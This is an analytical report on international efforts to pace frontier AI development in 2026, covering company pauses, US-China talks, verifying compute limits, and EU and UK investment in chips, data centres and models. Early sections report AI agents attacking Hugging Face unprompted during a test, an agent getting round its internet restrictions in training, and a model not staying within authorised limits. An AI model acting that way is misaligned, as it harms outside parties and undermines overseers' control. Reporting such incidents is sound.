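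In late July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They argued that no company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were not asking for an immediate slowdown, but for the means to slow down later.

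In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. He hoped the plan might give safety research "an extra year or two".

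Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. The second step is legally harder because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop products, so Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption.

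President Trump refused to slow AI development, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Beijing was also hostile. The state newspaper Global Times, which Alberto quotes, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology.

Beijing had some reason to be suspicious. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that the United States would not lose its lead in a slowdown. The New Indian Express columnist thinks this prepares for a world in which the leader pauses and the laggard rushes to catch up. In the KU Leuven model, the laggard stops rushing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Yet by the columnist's count, Amodei's essay has only one sentence about sharing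 information on AI incidents with Beijing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes American legislation that would include speed limits on AI's self-improvement, though he still opposes a full pause. Support for slowing down has also spread to unlikely people. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, once told Trump that America must win the "AI War". In November he warned that humanity could lose control of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

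### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work in August and September without any commitment from China. OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside cybersecurity tests, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

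OpenAI announced a wider pause after one of its agents got round restrictions on its internet access during training on 20 September. The company said it would halt all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

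These pauses show that some slowdowns are possible despite fear of China, and that a company can stop some work before its American competitors promise to do the same. But they were narrow responses to particular safety failures, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it ended the hold on its largest run. By early December Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI had evidently resumed at least some of the work it paused in September. The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index also rose in November.

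If the best Chinese models are about four months behind, a two-week pause would use up only roughly an eighth of the American lead. The year or two that Amodei wants would be three to six times as long as the lead. A slowdown might shrink the lead less than this suggests, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have fewer advances to copy. Even so, without a Chinese commitment, a slowdown that long would be far harder to justify than a short pause.

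The American government has also delayed access to American AI models. Fortune reports that it asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6 and applied export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks. Both measures restricted who could use finished models, so they did not directly slow the training of new ones.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

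The US and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow it down. Their trade negotiators, led by Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, held a first session on its risks and benefits in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. When Xi visited Washington later that week, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by the end of November.

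In their written statements, the United States referred to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and China referred to AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the American term, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

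Bessent suggested that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The US and China might agree on these dangers more easily than on the pace of development, since neither gains from them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the American government tightened its rules on rented chips. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that this understanding did not appear in any written statement after the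 talks.

Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a marked change from his earlier insistence that regulation would help China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would cover, how they would apply or when the governments would negotiate them. During the same trip, Trump had told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

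These announcements do not limit training, compute or the release of models. Bessent said that the military understanding would not affect the contest for AI supremacy and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, the economist Guo Shan argues that Trump may find it harder to keep promises to Xi now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

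### Whether limits could be verified

Hostile governments have verified limits on weapons before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect cheating from a distance. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect. The two superpowers agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests, but that treaty took effect only in 1990, after they settled on better ways to measure explosions. Under a 1987 treaty on missiles, each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

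Compute is the most promising thing to monitor in AI, because frontier training needs many chips and a lot of electricity. TSMC dominates the production of advanced processors, so inspectors could start by counting chips at a few factories. Satellites can spot large data centres. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Developers would also log how they trained the model, and inspectors could rerun small parts of the training to check the log.

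Critics reply that arms control worked because missiles are easy to count. Amodei cites the missile limits that the superpowers agreed in the 1970s as a model for limiting the speed of AI's self-improvement. The New Indian Express columnist objects that satellites cannot measure that speed, and that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the building would also have trouble telling the two apart, because reasoning models learn partly by generating many answers, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers.

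More efficient algorithms would also weaken any fixed limit on compute. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run that needs a 100-megawatt data centre today would need less than 4 megawatts in three years, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. A site that small would be easy to hide, and China could make some of the chips for it domestically.

These objections are strong against a treaty meant to control the pace of AI precisely, but weaker against a limit on the largest training runs. Inspectors could miss some violations as long as they made large ones risky enough that each government expected the other to comply. Such a limit would still allow considerable progress, because better methods would keep raising effective compute.

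## The European Union's part in investment and capability

The European Union (EU) has about 450 million people and an economy close to China's in size, but no technology company on the scale of Google or Alibaba. It affects AI in other ways. A Dutch company makes machines that every producer of advanced chips needs, European governments and savers invest in AI, European businesses buy a lot of AI from abroad, and EU law binds anyone who sells AI there. Rivalry between the United States and China has helped the EU as a supplier, but has had a more mixed effect on it as an investor, customer and regulator.

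### ASML and the Dutch licences

ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines can print very fine circuits because their light has a short wavelength:

smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the chipmaker's process. If k is 0.3, a good deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, with 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35, prints features about 43 nanometres wide. An EUV machine, with 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, prints features about 12 nanometres wide. ASML's newest EUV machines raise the aperture to 0.55, which reduces the width to about 7 nanometres.

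Chipmakers can also get finer patterns from DUV machines by exposing the same layer several times, which takes longer and causes more defects. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors this way, so the older machines matter to export controls too.

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. In 2019 American officials pressed the Dutch government to withhold a licence, and in 2023 the Dutch began requiring licences for the most advanced DUV machines as well. Washington has some direct power over ASML because the machines contain American parts. But Dutch licences help it avoid a dispute with an ally and let customs officers stop a machine before it leaves the Netherlands.

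The controls have cost ASML less than the fall in China's share of its sales suggests. China accounted for 49% of ASML's equipment sales in the first half of 2024, when Chinese chipmakers were stocking up, and 23% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its 2026 sales of €44–45 billion, or roughly €9 billion. ASML sold about €10.2 billion there in 2024, so the forecast implies that Chinese revenue will have fallen by about an eighth while total revenue will have grown by more than half.

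That comparison leaves out the EUV machines China would have bought. ASML could hardly build them now, since it expects demand to exceed its planned supply in both 2027 and 2028. The lost sales would hurt ASML much more if AI companies cut their orders.

Rivalry also creates customers, because both the United States and China want chip factories at home. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said on its third-quarter earnings call that Chinese demand would stay very strong in 2027 and beyond. Taiwan and South Korea together bought 63% of ASML's equipment that quarter, China 23%, the United States 13% and the rest of Asia 1%. Those shares add up to 100%, so Europe, where ASML is based, bought almost none.

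The main threat to ASML's Chinese business is now the proposed MATCH Act in the US Congress, which would further restrict DUV sales to China. Dassen said the act would speed up the development of Chinese competitors, according to a Reuters report cited in China's state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Yet the company's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that even with more motivation China had "a very, very long way to go" (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*). Both statements can be true, and both suit ASML, which wants to keep selling to China without alarming its shareholders.

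### InvestAI and the gigafactories

In February 2025, three weeks after the announcement of Stargate, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which she said would mobilise €200 billion for AI. Private investors had pledged €150 billion of that over five years, and the initial public money came from existing EU programmes. Even if all the money arrives, the total is about $220 billion, which is what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026.

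The best-known part of InvestAI is a plan for AI gigafactories, large data centres that would sell some of their computing to public bodies. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven. It offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The two sizes of project would receive different amounts:

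| | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| EU money for each, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for each, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |
| Processors after the first phase | 1× | about 2× |
| Processors after the second phase | 3× | at least 4× |

The last two rows use the number of advanced processors in Europe's most powerful existing AI Factory as the unit. They come from ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. (An AI Factory is a public supercomputing centre that helps companies and researchers use AI, and the EU has 19 of them.)

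If all seven projects go ahead, the EU will pay €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, with member states matching both amounts. Only the first phase has a firm budget, so Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the money committed at about €1 billion. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have yet to agree.

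The public share is also smaller than it looks. According to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, the Commission says public money will cover 34% of costs, but that share applies only to the AI chips. If chips make up 60% of the cost of a site, taxpayers would pay about 20% of it, before counting staff and electricity. ESPRIT, the European research programme of the 1980s, paid half the cost of its projects.

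#### Delays and doubtful demand

Nobody has started building a gigafactory. The Commission once expected to choose the winners by the end of 2025. It then set a bid deadline of 12 November 2026 and later moved it to 3 December for large sites. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributes the change to a lack of offers, but three weeks of the original period remained, so few bidders would have been ready anyway. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* gives the new deadline as 30 December, but other reports agree on 3 December. Bids for medium sites are due on 4 February 2027.

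Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called the November delay very regrettable. She said member states had asked for the delay so they could arrange finance and contracts, and she hoped projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations.

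Companies could express early interest at no cost, and some now doubt the business case. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026). Spain's Telefónica and the Nordic operator Telia are each bidding with partners. Industry experts cited by Fakti.bg say very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models.

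The same experts object to a rule that each site must divide its computing equally between training models and running them. They put actual demand at about 30% training and 70% running. If a site filled the half reserved for running models and attracted training work in the same proportion, it would use only 21% of its total capacity for training:

0.50 × 30 / 70 = 0.21

About 29% of the site would stand idle. An owner could raise usage by cutting the price of training, but that would also lower the return.

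#### What exists already

Europe's strongest public AI machine is JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia processors. It ranks among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC, the EU body running the gigafactory tender, expects a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, in 2027.

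If JUPITER is the benchmark for the gigafactories, the seven together would eventually hold at least 576,000 processors. Amazon says it installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate it would install as many in around three months, though many of its chips are less powerful than Nvidia's best. If construction takes the full 18 months the rules allow, the gigafactories could open in 2028 at the earliest.

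National plans add more investment, though again most of it has only been pledged. In February 2025 France announced €109 billion of AI investment, including €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. Most of this was private or foreign money, and it may overlap with the pledges behind InvestAI. In early 2026 Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia opened a €1 billion site with nearly 10,000 chips in Munich, Germany.

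#### European and Chinese private money

European private investment in AI is much smaller than America's but, on the usual measure, larger than China's. In 2024, investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies, $19 billion into companies in the EU and Britain, and $9 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI's 2025 index. Over a longer period, however, China ranked ahead of every European country. Al Majalla gives totals for 2013–24 of $471 billion for the United States, $119 billion for China and $28 billion for third-placed Britain. Germany, the highest-placed EU country, received about $13 billion.

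These figures leave out what companies spend from their own revenue. Alibaba and Tencent can pay for data centres out of shopping and gaming profits, and the Chinese state adds more money. The EU has no comparable internet companies, so its AI developers depend on investors for nearly all their funding. Fear of falling behind the United States and China has led European leaders to announce large programmes, but it has not yet produced an equivalent source of money.

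### Mistral

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, is the EU's leading developer of language models. It raised about €2.8 billion by selling shares between 2023 and September 2025. ASML provided €1.3 billion of that for a stake of about 11%, which valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML's investment exceeds the €1 billion the EU has firmly committed to the gigafactories.

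In the third quarter of 2026, ASML recorded a gain of about €510 million after revaluing its stake in Mistral. If ASML still owned 11%, Mistral's value had risen by about €4.6 billion. But Mistral still has far less money than its American competitors. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, around three times what Mistral had raised in its first two and a half years.

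Mistral has begun to build its own computing capacity. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is a little over a quarter of the 50,000 that DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly thought necessary for a model with 800 billion active parameters.

No model from the European Union has reached the frontier. American models have set every record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from GPT-4 onwards, and Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. When Mistral released Large 3 in December 2025, it said the model ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers. These votes partly reflect style, so they are a rougher guide to capability than tests with checkable answers.

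Rivalry nevertheless helps Mistral find customers. A government that worries about American or Chinese control may accept a somewhat weaker model that it can run on its own machines. The French armed forces signed a framework agreement with Mistral in early 2026. Such customers fund a European alternative, but those who mainly want independence have less reason to insist on the best model.

### Europe as a customer

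European businesses get most of their AI through American companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of Europe's cloud market in 2025, while European providers held 15%, according to Synergy Research Group. The AI market still has room to grow, since Eurostat found that only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI that year.

The United States uses its position as a supplier of AI chips in trade talks. In a joint US-EU statement in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, more than the entire €30 billion gigafactory plan. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with the American companies Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to supply the gigafactories. A European government could run its own data centre and still need American permission to replace the chips.

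In June 2026, American export controls temporarily cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, showing European customers that they could lose access to American models. According to Al Majalla, Reuters reported the following month that Chinese officials were considering limiting foreigners' access to some of their country's advanced AI. China could not withdraw open-weight models that Europeans had already downloaded, but it could stop companies from releasing new ones.

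Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, thinks middle powers can avoid choosing a side. Competition between the United States and China gives them some room to bargain, since each wants to sell to them. But Al Majalla reports that both governments are making it harder to combine American and Chinese products. This makes it harder for European buyers to switch between the two, and they would get the best terms if they could switch easily.

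### Whether EU rules hold back investment

The AI Act has been in force since August 2024 and applies to anyone who sells AI in the EU. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

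The most powerful models face extra duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report major incidents and protect the model from theft. A rough formula for training compute is

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. The largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An efficient developer can therefore build a strong model without automatically taking on the heaviest duties, though the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

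The EU has already relaxed part of its timetable. An amending law known as the Omnibus took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The first group was originally due in August 2026 and the second in August 2027. The Omnibus left the main duties for general-purpose models in place.

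Many companies say the rules discourage investment. More than 40 European ones, including ASML, Mistral and Airbus, asked the Commission in July 2025 to pause the Act for two years. Research on the EU's earlier privacy law gives them some support. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, 2021) found that investment in EU technology ventures fell relative to the United States after the law took effect in 2018. American companies have also withheld products from the EU, as Meta did with some of its models, citing unpredictable regulation.

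People who defend the rules reply that Europe lacks capital, cheap energy and a single market. Mario Draghi's 2024 report for the European Commission on competitiveness found that the EU raised only 5% of global venture capital funds, compared with 52% in the United States and 40% in China. The International Monetary Fund estimated that barriers between European countries act like a tariff of about 110% on services. A start-up that must adapt to different languages, company laws and tax systems will grow more slowly than an American one with the same product.

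Energy prices explain less of the investment gap than this reply suggests. Draghi reported that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. For the one-gigawatt data centre costed earlier, tripling the price of power would raise total yearly cost by only about 16%. That could determine where a company builds, but could not explain a gap of more than five to one in private investment. Long waits for a grid connection may do more damage, since expensive chips earn nothing until they have power.

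The timing also suggests that the AI Act is not the main cause of the gap with the United States, which was already huge before any duty under the Act applied. The main complaints about the gigafactories concern demand, public money and the terms of the tender. EU rules probably discourage some investment, especially by small companies that cannot spread legal costs over many customers, but loosening the AI Act would not give Mistral as much money as an American laboratory has.

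Rivalry has weakened the EU as a regulator, because European leaders partly justified the Omnibus by the need to compete with the United States and China. The EU keeps some influence because companies want to sell to its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, while Meta refused.

### European savers and an American bust

European savers own shares in American AI companies, mostly through funds and pensions. A fund that tracks the shares of rich countries has about 70% of its money in American companies, and Graham Allison estimates that AI companies make up at least 40% of the American market. A saver who puts €10,000 into such a fund therefore has about €2,800 in American AI. If those shares fell 40%, as China's STAR50 index did, the saver would lose about €1,120, or 11% of the investment, even if no other shares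 fell.

Economists writing on the European Central Bank's blog in August concluded that a stock market correction was likely but that its timing could not be predicted, according to Politis' *ECB Economists Say AI Stock Market Correction Is Likely*. They expected it to reach the euro area through investors' American shares and the close link between the two stock markets. The November falls were milder in Europe. European shares slipped 0.5% on 25 November, while the Nasdaq-100 fell more than 4% during the day, The Irish Times reported. Even so, Europe's technology index had lost roughly 12% that month.

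The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) finds that banks have no material direct exposure to a fall in AI assets. As of June, banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain, according to UA.News' *ECB warns borrowing boom for AI infrastructure poses risks to euro area*. The companies had drawn €13.3 billion of this, which is less than a third of CoreWeave's debt.

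The ECB is more concerned about investment funds and other lenders outside the banking system, where safeguards are less developed. Banks could suffer indirectly because they have close ties to these lenders. Europeans may also lend more to American AI companies, which increasingly sell bonds in euros. Croucher reports that the ECB cites forecasts that the biggest American technology companies will invest a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

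A bust would come at a bad time for Europe. The ECB says optimism about AI has partly offset the damage from this year's energy shock, and many euro-area governments already face their highest borrowing costs since the 2012 debt crisis. They would find it harder to match EU money for the gigafactories. However, chips would probably be cheaper, and even without a bust, a buyer who waits a year gets about 49% more computing for the same money at the recent rate of improvement.

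### Whether sovereign AI adds to world capability

While AI chips are scarce, a gigafactory that buys them mostly takes them from another customer. If that customer is an American frontier laboratory, sovereign AI might very slightly slow the improvement of the best models. European researchers could still use the chips to find methods that help everyone, as DeepSeek did with far fewer chips than a gigafactory would have. But a gigafactory duplicates work if it trains a European version of an existing model or runs models that an American cloud could have run.

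In a bust, the same purchases would do more good, because chipmakers would have unsold stock and governments that want independence would have a reason to keep buying after investors had stopped. But the €30 billion plan is too small to make much difference, since it equals about 17 days of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. Pressure on public budgets could also lead governments to cut it.

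Sovereign AI makes more sense as insurance. Al Majalla suggests that it may do little more than give a few wealthy states some protection, and compares it with British and French nuclear weapons, which did not change the balance between the superpowers. That protection could still be worth buying. Suppose losing access to foreign AI for a year would cost the EU 1% of its GDP, or about €190 billion. Spending €10 billion of public money would then pay off if it reduced the chance of that loss by a little over five percentage points. The gigafactories could keep running existing models during a dispute, though not for long without new American chips.

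The EU contributes much more to world capability through ASML, whose chipmaking machines no other country can replace. ASML had already planned to raise its capacity by 30% for 2028 and is now looking for ways to exceed that. If the rest of the supply chain keeps up, the extra machines would allow far more new computing than seven gigafactories could hold.

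## The United Kingdom's part in investment and capability

Britain is the world's third-largest AI market, after the United States and China, according to The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. It has excellent researchers and a respected government body that tests AI models, but little computing capacity. American companies make the frontier models that British businesses use, and they have promised to pay for many of the country's new data centres. Rivalry between the United States and China therefore affects Britain mostly through American companies and the American government.

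### Public plans and public compute

In January 2025 Keir Starmer's government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a list of 50 actions. A year later, the government counted 38 of them as complete in its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026).

The UK government aims to increase public compute, which the state lends to researchers and start-ups, twentyfold to 420 exaFLOPs by 2030. (An exaFLOP here means a billion billion operations a second.) The main machine so far is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. It provided nearly all of the rise in public compute from 2 exaFLOPs in 2024 to 21 in 2025.

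The £2 billion budget for this looks tight but plausible. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million, so another 399 exaFLOPs at the same price would cost about £4.3 billion. But if the amount of computing a pound buys keeps growing by 49% a year, the price will halve in less than two years, and the government could reach its target by buying most of the chips in 2027 or later.

Even so, Britain would fall further behind. Twentyfold growth over five years is about 1.8-fold a year, while additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year. If total world capacity grew that fast for five years, it would rise 98-fold, and Britain's public machines would make up only about a fifth of their present share. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, seemed to accept this in January 2026 when she said "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, as quoted in The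 Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

Demand for public computing is high. Sherman (2026), in *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, reports that the government's Sovereign AI Fund received more than 200 applications requesting a total of 67 million hours of chip time. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if it did nothing else. Sherman works for a company that sells computing, and applicants tend to ask for a lot when computing is free, but the figure suggests that the new machines would be used.

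The government also encourages private companies to build by helping them get planning permission and electricity in the five AI growth zones it has named: Oxfordshire, North East England, Lanarkshire, North Wales and South Wales. It credits the zones with £28.2 billion of investment. It says companies have pledged £68 billion across the country since January 2025, but pledges on this scale are a poor guide to what companies will build.

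The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to invest in British AI companies. In November 2026 it joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, which designs AI chips in London and Bristol. The round valued Fractile at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The unit also runs a £180 million scheme that makes the state an early customer of British AI companies. One of the first two winners, Doubleword, will try to make the government's computing cheaper, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

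The autumn 2026 Budget provided just over £700 million for AI, but only £60 million of that went to the Sovereign AI Fund. In *Budget Bytes*, the industry group techUK calls the sovereign AI money modest by global standards. *'Resilience or reliance'* (Koopman, 2026) reports that British technology executives had asked in September for more than £20 billion of sovereign AI infrastructure.

### American promises

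Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal during President Trump's state visit in September 2025. It covers joint work on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, and it binds neither government. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion of investment in Britain alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure.

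| Project | Promise | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Google data centre, Waltham Cross | part of £5 billion over two years | opened in September 2025 |
| Tech Prosperity Deal | cooperation between governments | suspended in December 2025, partly revived since February 2026 |
| Stargate UK | up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in early 2026, perhaps 31,000 later | on hold since April 2026 |
| Microsoft and Nscale, Loughton | about 23,000 Nvidia chips from early 2027 | Microsoft reportedly withdrew in October 2026 |

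The United States paused the deal between the two governments within three months. In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before work on the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. American officials objected to Britain's rules on food and industrial goods, its online safety law and its digital services tax. Work restarted cautiously in February 2026 with talks on nuclear power, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*.

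Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that have such taxes. In August, after his administration said the threat was "not a bluff", Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer as prime minister that summer, would give up the tax only once a global alternative existed, according to a Politico report that Kirkwood cites.

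### Why the data centres stalled

The trade dispute did not obviously stop any data centre. OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation when it paused Stargate UK, a project it had planned with Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale. The regulation was mainly copyright law, because the government had dropped a plan to let AI developers train on protected work without permission.

British energy costs are a serious problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* describes them as the highest in Europe. British industry has recently paid about four times as much for electricity as American industry. That difference would raise the total yearly cost of the one-gigawatt data centre described earlier by about 24%. Electricity discounts in growth zones in Scotland and North East England close only a small part of the gap.

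OpenAI's other decisions suggest that electricity prices were not the whole reason. Quartz (2026) reported that it also failed to agree terms with Nscale for a site at Narvik in Norway, where power is cheap. In March it had reportedly dropped plans to expand a data centre in Texas, partly over financing, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project*.

Stargate UK had hardly begun. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* reported that in April there was no construction or planning application for new data-centre capacity at Cobalt Park, the project's only named site. Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI was probably also limiting its risks before a stock market listing and pressing ministers for more support.

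Nscale was going to install about 23,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Microsoft at a data centre in Loughton, Essex. The data centre would have had nearly ten times the processing speed of Isambard-AI. It had a planned opening date, but officials at the national grid reportedly told Nscale that they did not expect to supply the site with power until the 2030s. Mint's *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale’s UK AI data centre project* cites a Guardian report that the site was still a scaffolding yard in March.

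Microsoft has not explained its withdrawal. Nscale's spokesperson mentioned an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue" and said the company was looking at other sources of power, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft pulls out of UK data centre deal with Nscale*. Some other British projects must wait almost a decade for a grid connection, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*.

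These delays matter more to Britain than to progress in frontier AI. Microsoft took over the capacity at Narvik that OpenAI had wanted, and OpenAI plans to rent it from Microsoft. Chips that cannot go to Essex will usually go somewhere else, so the best models can improve about as fast as before. But Britain loses the construction work and a secure local supply of computing.

### DeepMind and Arm

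Much of Britain's contribution to AI belongs to foreign companies. DeepMind began in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later for a reported £400 million. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its main American AI research group. The combined group, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London and leads work on Gemini, Google's family of frontier models. Two of its scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

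Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies. SoftBank bought it for about £24 billion in 2016 and kept roughly 90% when Arm listed its shares in New York in 2023. Arm is best known for phone processors, but data centres also use its designs to manage the work of AI chips. Each Nvidia AI chip in Isambard-AI is joined to an Arm-based processor, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Arm's technology in their own server processors.

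Whether DeepMind's work counts as British or American capability hardly matters for how fast the best models improve, because a better training method helps Gemini just as much whether someone finds it in London or in California. Google's money and chips may even have let DeepMind's researchers achieve more than they could have as an independent British company. Britain also taxes their salaries, and some of them leave to start companies nearby.

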